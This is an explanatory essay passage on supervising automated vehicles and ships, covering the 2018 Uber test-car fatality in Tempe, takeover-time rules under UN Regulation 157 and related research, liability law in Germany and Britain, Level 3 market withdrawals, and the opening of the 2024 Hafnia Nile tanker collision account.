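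## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was alone in a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test its self-driving software in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike George McGee, who was driving his own car home, she was supervising the car as her job. At 9:58 p.m. the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue away from any crossing.

Uber was aiming for Level 4 automation, which would need no human fallback on mapped routes. Until the software was good enough, an operator had to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so in practice Vasquez had the duties of a Level 2 driver. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what she and the software did.

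### Six seconds

The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. Herzberg was walking from the central reservation on the car's left.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects her, no path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
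| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, emergency recognised, one-second delay begins |
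| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends, alert sounds, car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected something in the road early enough, but the software failed to work out where it was going. The software predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It therefore repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no history of movement. It assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle would probably follow its lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

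The software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross away from a crossing, although it could predict this from the movements of someone it had tracked consistently as a pedestrian. Yet Uber trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

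### The one-second delay

Uber's engineers worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. They defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If braking within the limits could then prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact.

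Uber's delay rule was stranger than the late braking thresholds of ordinary cars, which wait while there is still time to stop. Uber's software started waiting only when it could no longer stop the car within its own limits, so it could avoid the collision only if the hazard moved away or turned out smaller than it had seemed. The NTSB accepted that a delay might be reasonable in experimental software, which will produce false alarms, but found that combining it with the ban on braking to soften a crash had made the tests more dangerous.

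The delay may have mattered less than it seems, because the software also limited how fast braking could build up. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph, and she would have had nearly half a second longer to get clear. With the limit in place, the impact speed would still have been 30 mph or more. By then the software had missed most of its chance to slow the car, which it could have done gently over the previous four seconds if it had predicted her path. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let braking build up four times as fast and allowed hard braking to soften an impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

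### The brakes Volvo had fitted

The XC90 came with its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians and cyclists. They switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because Uber's radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

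Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. It missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the stated limit for detecting pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, drove a real XC90 towards a dummy with a bicycle at the same speed, and the car either avoided it or slowed significantly.

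By December 2018, Uber had changed its radar frequencies and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking should take priority, so the two systems could run together. Until then, if Uber's software misjudged a hazard, the operator was the only remaining safeguard.

### What the operator was doing

Vasquez had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash, she looked down at the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look, 26.5 seconds, came on the same stretch of road during the first lap. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and back up about 1 second before it. The alert came too late for anyone to respond, so she must have reached for the wheel because she had seen Herzberg.

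The backup driver's phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone, which she had put in the console before setting off. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no input from her at the time. Her lawyers later said that the show was playing on the passenger seat while she read a staff messaging program on a work phone on her knee, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). If so, Uber's messages may have distracted her, but in either version she was not watching the road.

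Street lights lit the road, and nothing blocked the operator's view of Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to avoid the crash. This allowed for the bend the car was leaving, where even a careful driver might not have looked that far across the road. The estimate seems slightly low. Investigators appear to have subtracted the full braking time from the time to impact, but a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one moving at constant speed. Calculating from the distances instead gives about 2.6 to 4.2 seconds.

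The hypothetical driver in the earlier examples, who responds in 1.5 seconds, could have stopped with about a second to spare after leaving the bend. An operator who needed four seconds, as some people do when they take back control from an automated car, would have hit Herzberg at full speed. To shorten response times, Uber required operators to hover their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake.

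### How Uber supervised the supervisors

Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each test car, one watching the road and the other making notes on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let the company run more cars. Operators no longer had a colleague beside them who could also notice hazards and might have objected if they watched a television show.

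A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. These reviews still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. It therefore knew some operators used their phones and had the means to find others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez, who had received an award for her performance in late 2017.

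An automatic alert might have helped too. On average, the safety driver looked down for about 10 of every 30 seconds, right at the limit in Euro NCAP's later driver-monitoring criteria. Those criteria also limit a single look away from the road to three seconds, which would have triggered an alert three seconds before impact, barely in time to stop. Ford's five-second timer would have sounded only as she looked up.

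The division running the tests had over 1,000 staff but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also filled that role. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road, because of her phone, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. In a separate statement, the Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called Uber complacent too, because it had dropped the second operator when everything seemed to be going well.

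### One prosecution

Herzberg's family settled with Uber less than two weeks after the crash, according to 12News. Maricopa County's prosecutor had worked with Uber before, so Sheila Polk, the prosecutor in neighbouring Yavapai County, decided whether to charge the company. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" and gave no reasons. She also thought the video of the crash probably misrepresented what happened, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see.

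The case then went back to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in August 2020. She pleaded not guilty. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reports that road-safety advocates objected to charging only the person behind the wheel and not her employer or others.

On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completes the probation, the court can reduce the conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour. Arizona Revised Statutes' *Endangerment; classification* (2023) defines the offence as recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Recklessness is more culpable than negligence, but the prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant caused a death. Because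 of the plea, no jury heard the competing accounts of the phones or weighed Uber's part in the crash, whereas the jury in Miami later weighed Tesla's part in a different crash.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the pattern the advocates objected to. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails as a whole, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over what the machine did. This protects the technology's reputation. An Observer column reproduced on the blog Memex puts Uber's safety driver in this position, along with the Three Mile Island nuclear plant operators and the Air France pilots from Elish's other cases.

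The last 1.2 seconds in Tempe fit her description closely. The software recognised the emergency but waited a second before alerting Vasquez, by which time nobody could have prevented the collision. The prosecutions fit it too, since only the person with the least influence over the design of the tests faced a charge. However, the technology was not fully protected, because Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests and the company closed its operation in Tempe.

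The main objection is that Vasquez had accepted a paid duty to watch the road. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the court that she had "one job and one job only". Uber had trained her for three weeks, including practice with dummies that stepped into the road, and she knew that phones were forbidden. She was not meant to wait for an alert. She controlled where she looked, and looking up a few seconds earlier would probably have saved Herzberg. This makes her easier to blame than a car owner misled by advertising about what the car can do.

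A reply to this objection on Visual Expert, a site on human vision and accidents, argues that people supervising automation perform much worse than people driving, so blaming Vasquez contradicts the evidence on supervision in the Board's own analysis. That is a good reason to doubt that a typical operator would have used those 2 to 4 seconds well, but it is a weaker defence of Vasquez, who was streaming a show from the start of the trip, before boredom could have worn down her attention. Her 73 uneventful laps may explain why she thought this was safe, but they don't excuse it. Her fault still does not make it reasonable for Uber to rely on one unsupervised person. Her lawyer told the judge that a crash was only a matter of time under this arrangement.

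### Was there a gap?

Elish is concerned with blame that falls on the wrong person, whereas Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), described cases in which nobody can fairly be blamed. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. When a machine learns from experience, its makers may be unable to predict its behaviour and its operator unable to control it. Matthias argued that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

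In Tempe, the software's shifting classifications come closest to a responsibility gap. No engineer chose to classify Herzberg as a vehicle 4.2 seconds before impact, and probably none could have foreseen it. But people did decide that a new classification should erase her earlier positions, that the car should wait one second before braking, and that Volvo's automatic braking should be off. They also knew that experimental software would make mistakes. Responsibility was spread among many people, which makes it hard to prosecute but does not remove it. The legal outcome still looks like a gap, because no court convicted anyone of causing Herzberg's death.

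Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to specify what would prevent such gaps in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted two conditions from philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires its actions to be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

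Uber's car failed the tracking condition for most of the six seconds. Everyone involved would have agreed that a car should slow down for a person in the road, and that if it cannot avoid hitting someone, it should still reduce its speed before impact. The software did not respond to the first of these reasons because it could not work out where Herzberg was going, and Uber had designed it not to act on the second.

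Tracing is harder to judge. Vasquez knew that the road was her responsibility, and investigators found that she understood how to operate the system. But she could not see how the software had classified Herzberg or know that it was holding back the brakes. The engineers could understand the rules behind this behavior, but nobody at Uber had the dedicated job of judging whether one person could make up for them. The people who understood the system were mostly not the people responsible for it on the road, so the tracing condition was at best weakly met. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify how much understanding is enough, which limits the condition's use in court.

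Their account separates meaningful control from having a person at the wheel. Volvo's automatic brakes would have acted without waiting for Vasquez. Leaving them on would still have made the car respond better to what its designers and operator wanted, so switching them off gave her more to do but no more control.

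## Ten seconds to take over: the UN rule for automated lane keeping

McGee, Vasquez and the two Ford drivers all had to watch the road. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that take over this task on motorways, so the driver may look away until the car issues a takeover request. It was the first UN regulation for automated driving, and it applies to Level 3 cars, which have conditional automation. If the driver does not respond, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts bringing itself to a stop.

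The regulation came into force on 22 January 2021. The United Nations lists 57 parties to it, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. The original text limited automated lane keeping to 60 km/h. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the version in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself while stopping for an unresponsive driver. The system works only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Four later supplements, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), cover matters such as data records and lane changes but do not change the takeover timings.

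Manufacturers must also set the system's top speed in each model according to how far ahead the sensors can reliably see. At any speed the system allows, the car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle. Ford did not base BlueCruise's speed limits on whether the car could do this.

### From the request to a standstill

A car issues a takeover request when it approaches a planned limit, such as its motorway exit, or detects something unplanned, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. It also issues one if part of the system fails, or if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. The table below shows what happens if the driver does not respond. The last row is for a car travelling at 130 km/h and braking at 4 metres per second squared, normally the maximum the regulation allows in this situation.

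| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, shuts off any film or game on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include vibration |
| 10 s at the earliest | Switches on the hazard lights and begins the minimum-risk manoeuvre |
| About 19 s | Comes to a standstill |

The minimum-risk manoeuvre is a controlled stop wherever the car can reach with the least danger. That may be the hard shoulder, or the car's own lane if it cannot get any further. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing.

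At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres during the ten-second wait and another 163 while braking. For a planned event, the regulation requires the car to issue the request early enough to stop before reaching the event, so at this speed it must issue the request at least 524 metres away. At 60 km/h, 201 metres are enough.

Unplanned events come with no such guarantee, because the car only has to issue the request when it detects the problem. Suppose its sensors detect a closed lane 300 metres ahead at 130 km/h. At that speed the closure is 8.3 seconds away, so the driver cannot have ten seconds. The car has to keep driving during the request, and to stop gently before the closure it must start braking in less than four seconds. It normally has to wait ten seconds for the driver, but the regulation lets it stop during the request if something blocks its path. After a severe failure, such as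 a sudden loss of tyre pressure, it may begin the minimum-risk manoeuvre immediately.

The safety of this arrangement depends mostly on what happens when the driver doesn't respond to the takeover request. Under Regulation 157, the car must manage the whole situation until it has stopped. BlueCruise also slows the car if the driver ignores every alert, but its software was never able to monitor the road on its own. Stopping in a motorway lane is risky because other drivers may hit the stationary car, as the Ford drivers did. That is a good reason to require lane-changing ability above 60 km/h, though it only helps where there is a hard shoulder or a gap in the traffic.

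### When a collision is imminent

When a collision is imminent, the car must respond itself rather than rely on the driver. It must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as it can if necessary, or swerving if that is at least as safe. The regulation defines a collision as imminent if the car could avoid it only by braking at 5 metres per second squared or more.

At 130 km/h, a collision with a stationary obstacle counts as imminent at a distance of 130 metres, when the time to collision is 3.6 seconds. Even the attentive driver invented for the earlier examples could no longer stop at that point, because they would have to start responding at 4.1 seconds. A car that brakes equally hard needs 2.6 seconds, so it has about one second to spare. The rule therefore includes Bainbridge's condition that failures arriving within seconds need a reliable automatic response.

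There is a similar calculation for a vehicle that cuts in. The car must avoid hitting it if the time to collision, once the other vehicle has clearly entered the lane, exceeds

closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds,

provided the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. This has the same form as the stopping calculation for a human driver, with 0.35 seconds in place of the response time. If a car at 130 km/h meets a vehicle cutting in at 80 km/h, the limit is 1.5 seconds, or a gap of 21 metres. The invented driver would need 2.5 seconds. Below the limit, the car may be unable to prevent the crash but still has to try, and it may not switch itself off because the situation has become too difficult. In Key Largo, by contrast, Autopilot disengaged 1.65 seconds before impact.

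Under Regulation 157, the driver can normally override the system at any time, but during an emergency manoeuvre the car may delay handing over control until the danger has passed. It may also weaken or block a steering or pedal input that the system predicts would cause a collision. By contrast, Regulation 152, on ordinary automatic emergency braking, requires the car to let the driver interrupt the braking. Giving the car more authority makes sense when the driver may have been watching a film a second earlier. But in Muslim and Itoh's first simulator experiment, taking the steering away from drivers contributed to crashes when the sensors had missed a hazard, and Regulation 157 cannot rule out such crashes.

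### What counts as taking over

While the system is driving, the car must check that the driver is able to take over. It needs at least two signs of this within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. Without them it must warn the driver and, after 15 seconds of warning, issue a takeover request. A driver who falls asleep just after passing these checks could therefore sleep for 55 seconds before the car starts to stop: 30 before the warning begins, 15 more before the takeover request and another 10 after it. That delay would be alarming in a Level 2 car, but it is tolerable here if the car really can drive by itself for that long.

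The driver can end a takeover request by holding the steering wheel, but only if they are also attentive. The car judges this from whether they are looking mainly at the road or at the mirrors, or have turned their head towards the task of driving. The driver can also take over by steering with enough force, by braking harder than the car while holding the wheel, by accelerating while holding it, or by using a switch that is protected against accidental use.

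Pressing a pedal without holding the wheel does not switch the system off, but it triggers a takeover request if the pressure is more than accidental. Pressing the accelerator must never leave the car unable to meet the regulation's other requirements. This rules out what happened at Key Largo, where the car steered but would not brake. When the driver takes over, emergency braking stays on, but the regulation forbids the car to drop automatically into a lower level of assistance, such as lane-centring. Otherwise, a driver who expected the car to steer could mistake partial automation for the system that had just been monitoring the road.

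The regulation sets a minimum time that the car must wait for the driver to respond, but no minimum before the driver can take control. This is a weakness because someone who grabs the wheel and looks up after two seconds has validly taken over, even if they don't know the reason for the request. The hazard may still be eight seconds away, but the automated steering has already switched off. The ten-second minimum therefore helps slow drivers more than hasty ones. Carmakers may soften the change by fading out steering support gradually, but they aren't required to.

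### How long drivers take

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined the results of 129 studies of drivers taking back control, some of which involved Level 2 systems. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent and when they had already taken over in the same experiment. They took longer when they had been using a hand-held device.

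The result for hand-held devices shows a limit of the regulation, because the car can stop a film on its own screen when it issues the request but cannot stop the driver from using a phone or tablet. The driver has to notice the request, stop reading and put the device down before they can steer. Prior experience also matters because a participant who has just practised knows what the signal means and that another may follow, whereas an owner may get the first serious request after months of uneventful driving. Experiments that average several takeovers per person will therefore tend to underestimate how long drivers need to take over.

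A later review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), covers 100 articles and focuses on the time budget, the interval from the request to the hazard or the system's limit. The experiments it lists include those of Gold and colleagues (2013), Clark and Feng (2017), Dogan and colleagues (2021), Shahini and colleagues (2023) and Wu and colleagues (2024), each of which varied the time drivers were given.

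| Experiment | Time budgets | Mean takeover times |
|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues | 5, 7 s | 2.10, 2.89 s |
| Clark and Feng | 4.5, 7.5 s | 2.07, 1.91 s |
| Dogan and colleagues | 4, 8 s | 2.28, 2.80 s |
| Shahini and colleagues | 5, 8, 10 s | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 3, 7, 11, 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 s |

Drivers with more time mostly took longer, as Zhang's meta-analysis also found. Someone with ten seconds can finish a sentence, look in the mirrors and decide between braking and changing lanes, while someone with four has to act at once. Takeover time therefore depends on what drivers choose to do as well as what they are able to do. Quick responses under pressure are often poor because drivers tend to overreact. Drivers who average 2 seconds under a tight budget may need longer to respond well, and the drivers who averaged 19.79 seconds may have needed less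 time than they took.

### Is ten seconds about right?

Researchers have recommended time budgets between 5 and 15 seconds, so the UN's 10 seconds is in the middle of that range. Many experiments gave distracted drivers 7 seconds, but Gold and colleagues found that drivers still understood the situation poorly with that much time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) thought 7 seconds might be too short for most drivers in real takeovers. Wan and Wu (2018), who tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds, considered 10 seconds acceptable.

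Liang and colleagues divide the time budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer.

The buffer is the time left to steady the car and deal with the hazard after the driver has begun to steer or brake. They subtract typical takeover times from the recommended budgets and get an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The total of 8.65 seconds is a little below the UN minimum. It supports ten seconds less strongly than it seems to, because some researchers based their recommendations on few collisions and others on whether drivers felt comfortable. In a study by Yin and Pan (2020), older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

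With a much longer minimum, the request could come long before anything appears to be wrong, and drivers may take it for a false alarm, as Huang and Pitts (2022) pointed out. The right length also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker (2022) found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. The regulation allows this, since ten seconds is only a minimum. But the prediction would rely partly on an eye-tracking camera, which they describe as sensitive to lighting and obstructions. If the camera registered a driver looking at a phone as watching the road, as Ford's apparently did in Philadelphia, the car could shorten the time for a driver who needed more.

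### Why the mean is the wrong figure

A safety limit has to work for slow drivers, and some take several times as long as the average to respond, although nobody can respond in much less than half a second. Melcher and colleagues (2015) gave drivers 10 seconds to take over and recorded times from 1.4 to 6.7 seconds, with a median of 3.5 seconds.

Li and colleagues (2018) provide enough figures for a rough calculation. Older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. Assume that their times follow a log-normal distribution, a common curve for measurements with a long tail on one side. Then:

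- 42% of these drivers take longer than the mean of 4.33 seconds
- 16% take longer than 6 seconds
- 5% take longer than 7.8 seconds
- about 1 in 80 take longer than 10 seconds

A limit set at the mean would be too short for about four in ten of these drivers. The 6-second threshold matters because Li et al. (2021) tested buffers of 3 to 6 seconds and found that drivers needed at least 4 to keep collisions below a chosen rate. With a ten-second budget, anyone who takes more than 6 seconds has less than 4 seconds left. The last figure is the least certain because it depends on the assumed shape of the curve's far tail, where experiments with a few dozen people have almost no data.

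Under Regulation 157, if a driver fails to respond, the car should stop with its hazard lights on. One driver in 80 failing to respond would be unacceptable if the result were a crash, but the ten seconds do not need to be enough for everyone as long as the minimum-risk manoeuvre works and does not become routine. The 16% may be the greater worry, because they do take over, which cancels the manoeuvre, and then have little time to deal with whatever prompted the request.

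### Hands before understanding

Takeover times differ between studies partly because researchers define a takeover differently. Some measure the time until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues count the first deliberate input as the takeover, typically when the driver turns the wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake more than a tenth of the way.

Drivers move their hands first because the movement is close to a reflex. Zeeb and colleagues (2016) and Yoon and Ji (2019) found that the time people take to get physically ready hardly changes between situations. The time they take to work out what to do depends much more on the scene. Körber and colleagues (2016) measured a mean takeover time of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic for young drivers with no other task. The drivers had to reach equally far for the wheel in both cases, so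 they presumably spent the extra time finding the other vehicles and choosing a response.

The regulation requires drivers to look at the road as well as hold the wheel, which partly checks whether they understand the situation. It cannot go much further, because a camera cannot detect what a driver has understood. The 21 people who crashed on Victor's test track were looking at the obstacle with their hands on the wheel, and they would probably have passed this test.

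### What simulators cannot show

Most of this evidence comes from driving simulators, and takeovers in real cars can be quite different. Favarò and colleagues (2019) collected 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from Zhang's meta-analysis. The manufacturers' drivers were probably mostly professionals testing prototypes, who were supposed to be watching the road, as Vasquez was, so these times don't show that ordinary owners are faster than the simulators suggest.

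Nobody can die in a simulator, which may make people slower to act or more willing to try a risky swerve. Participants also know that they are in a study and that something will probably happen before the session ends. A laboratory cannot show how many owners will have fallen asleep, climbed halfway into the back seat or put a laptop on their knees when a takeover request comes. The best evidence would be records of real requests to ordinary owners. Regulation 157 requires cars to store data on who was in control and when, but too few people bought these cars for the records to provide much information about rare failures.

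### Who answers for the car

The regulation sets conditions for approving a car and leaves the driver's legal duties to each country. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers turn away from the road while such a system is driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a role, the "user-in-charge", for someone who sits within reach of the controls while the car drives itself. The government planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

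| | Driver in Germany | User-in-charge in Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | May look away, but must stay alert enough to take over, and must do so if the system has obviously left the conditions it is meant for | Commits no offence through the way the car drives |
| During the request | Must take over without delay | Keeps this immunity until they take control or the time allowed runs out |
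| Afterwards | Has the ordinary duties of a driver, and is in breach if they ignored the request | Has the ordinary duties of a driver, even without having touched the wheel |

German law therefore still treats the person as the driver throughout. It also requires them to notice some problems without a takeover request, which is awkward because it lets them look away. A burst tyre would presumably be obvious even to someone reading, but worn lane markings would not. British law imposes no such duty to notice problems. A car qualifies as self-driving only if nobody needs to monitor it, so the user-in-charge can wait for the request.

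The two laws also treat the ten seconds differently. German law requires the driver to take over "without delay" but does not specify a number of seconds. A driver who spends seven seconds putting away a laptop and looking around may have acted reasonably, but a court would have to decide that afterwards, much as it would decide what "early" means under the COLREGs. In Britain, the car's authorisation sets the time allowed for the transition, and the user-in-charge knows that immunity lasts until that time ends. This is fairer to the person, provided the period is long enough for slow drivers.

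Neither law makes an injured person wait, as the Benavides family has had to, for a decision on whether the driver or the manufacturer is liable. In Germany, the vehicle's registered keeper is liable whether or not anyone was at fault, and the keeper's insurer pays. The driver can avoid liability by showing that they did nothing wrong. In Britain, a 2018 Act makes the insurer pay first when a car causes an accident while driving itself, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The 2024 Act also requires a company to answer to the regulator for how each authorised car drives.

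Press accounts describe the manufacturers' position more simply. Edmunds' *First Drive*, an American review from 2023, said Mercedes-Benz would be "on the hook" for an accident while its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, was on. According to auto motor und sport's *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege*, legal responsibility for BMW's system passed from the driver to the car and its maker. These summaries fit the period before a takeover request reasonably well, but they don't settle what happens if the driver responds too slowly or takes over and then makes a mistake. A carmaker's general assurance would not remove the driver's duties under German law.

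### Off the market

Mercedes-Benz and BMW were the first to sell such cars in Europe, but by late 2026 neither offered the feature on its revised flagship. Mercedes got approval in December 2021 and sold Drive Pilot in Germany from May 2022, for use at up to 60 km/h at first and later up to 95 km/h, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. BMW sold its system, Personal Pilot L3, from 2024 until this spring. Stellantis announced a Level 3 system in February 2025 but shelved it before it went on sale, according to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

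The main reason was that buyers paid a lot for something they could seldom use. BMW's system cost €5,110 in Germany, worked only up to 60 km/h and did not work in roadworks, in rain or below 3°C, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026). BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said that demand was too low to make a profit. In the United States, owners paid $2,500 a year for Mercedes's Drive Pilot, which worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. Edmunds found that it also needed another vehicle close in front. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, adds that Mercedes had ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied the system's laser sensors and later went bankrupt.

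The regulation's 130 km/h limit was therefore well above the speed that any system sold by these two companies allowed. Part of the cost of Level 3 came from the manufacturer's responsibility for the car while the system is on, which, according to auto motor und sport, requires much more testing and documentation. A Level 2 system avoids much of this work by keeping the driver in charge. BMW's new Level 2 system costs €1,450, less than a third of the price of the Level 3 option.

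BMW and Mercedes both say they are still working on higher levels of automation. BMW is doing so despite weak demand, according to *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026). Accounts of Mercedes's plans conflict. Auto.cz reports that the company is preparing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h but has given no date, while Motor1's *Mercedes était 'trop en avance' sur la conduite sans les mains* reports that it intends to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4 after 2030. Both reports draw on the same recent remarks by Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, who said the company had been too early.

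In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object, and the new regulation will take effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do. A proposed supplement to Regulation 157, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under the new rules.

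Meanwhile, Mercedes is bringing out a Level 2 system in the United States that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some motorways at up to 85 mph (Bierenkoven, *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*). That is more than twice the top speed of the American Drive Pilot, but drivers must watch the road the whole time, and the ten-second rule does not apply to them.

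## The tanker Hafnia Nile, 2024: collision alarms silenced

Regulation 157 normally gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond, but a ship's officer usually has far longer. Early on 19 July 2024, the Singapore-registered tanker *Hafnia Nile* was approaching an anchored tanker, the *Ceres I*, off the east coast of Malaysia. The two crews first noticed each other when the ships were more than six nautical miles apart. At the *Hafnia Nile*'s speed of 14 knots, that left about 26 minutes. But the officer of the watch was out of the wheelhouse for much of that time and returned about a minute before the collision. Both radars could have alerted him earlier, but someone had silenced the collision alarms on one and deactivated them on the other.

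The collision killed one of the *Ceres I*'s crew, named by Lloyd's List as Sellakkannu Shanmugasundaram, and injured two others. Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau published its final report on 28 December 2025. *Fatal South China Sea Collision* (Schuler, 2026) and *Singapore Cites Fatigue, Manning and Safety Culture in Fatal 2024 Accident* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) set out the report's findings.

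### The last half-hour

The *Hafnia Nile* had left Singapore for Japan with about 300,000 barrels of naphtha, a highly flammable oil product. The officer of the watch was the second mate, who had joined the ship at noon the day before after flying overnight from Colombo. The port call was busy, with refuelling, inspections and a crew change. In the 38.5 hours before his watch, he had less than two hours of uninterrupted rest, which ended when someone tested the fire alarm without notice. The master told investigators that the chief mate customarily did not take the first watch after a long port stay, because the work in port left him too tired. The watch therefore went to the second mate, who was also tired.

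At about 5:40 a.m., near the end of a six-hour watch, the second mate went to write two reports in the chartroom, which was separated from the wheelhouse only by a curtain. The bureau concluded that the reports could have waited until the next day. He left an able seafarer alone in the wheelhouse, except when he came back to adjust the course.

A third ship was approaching on a south-westerly course, so the *Hafnia Nile* had to pass between it and the *Ceres I*. The two accounts of the report differ on how much room it had. Schuler says the gap between the other two ships was 0.7 miles, while The Maritime Executive says the *Hafnia Nile* would have passed 0.7 miles from the *Ceres I*. Both distances are less than the mile that the Nautical Institute suggests for restricted waters.

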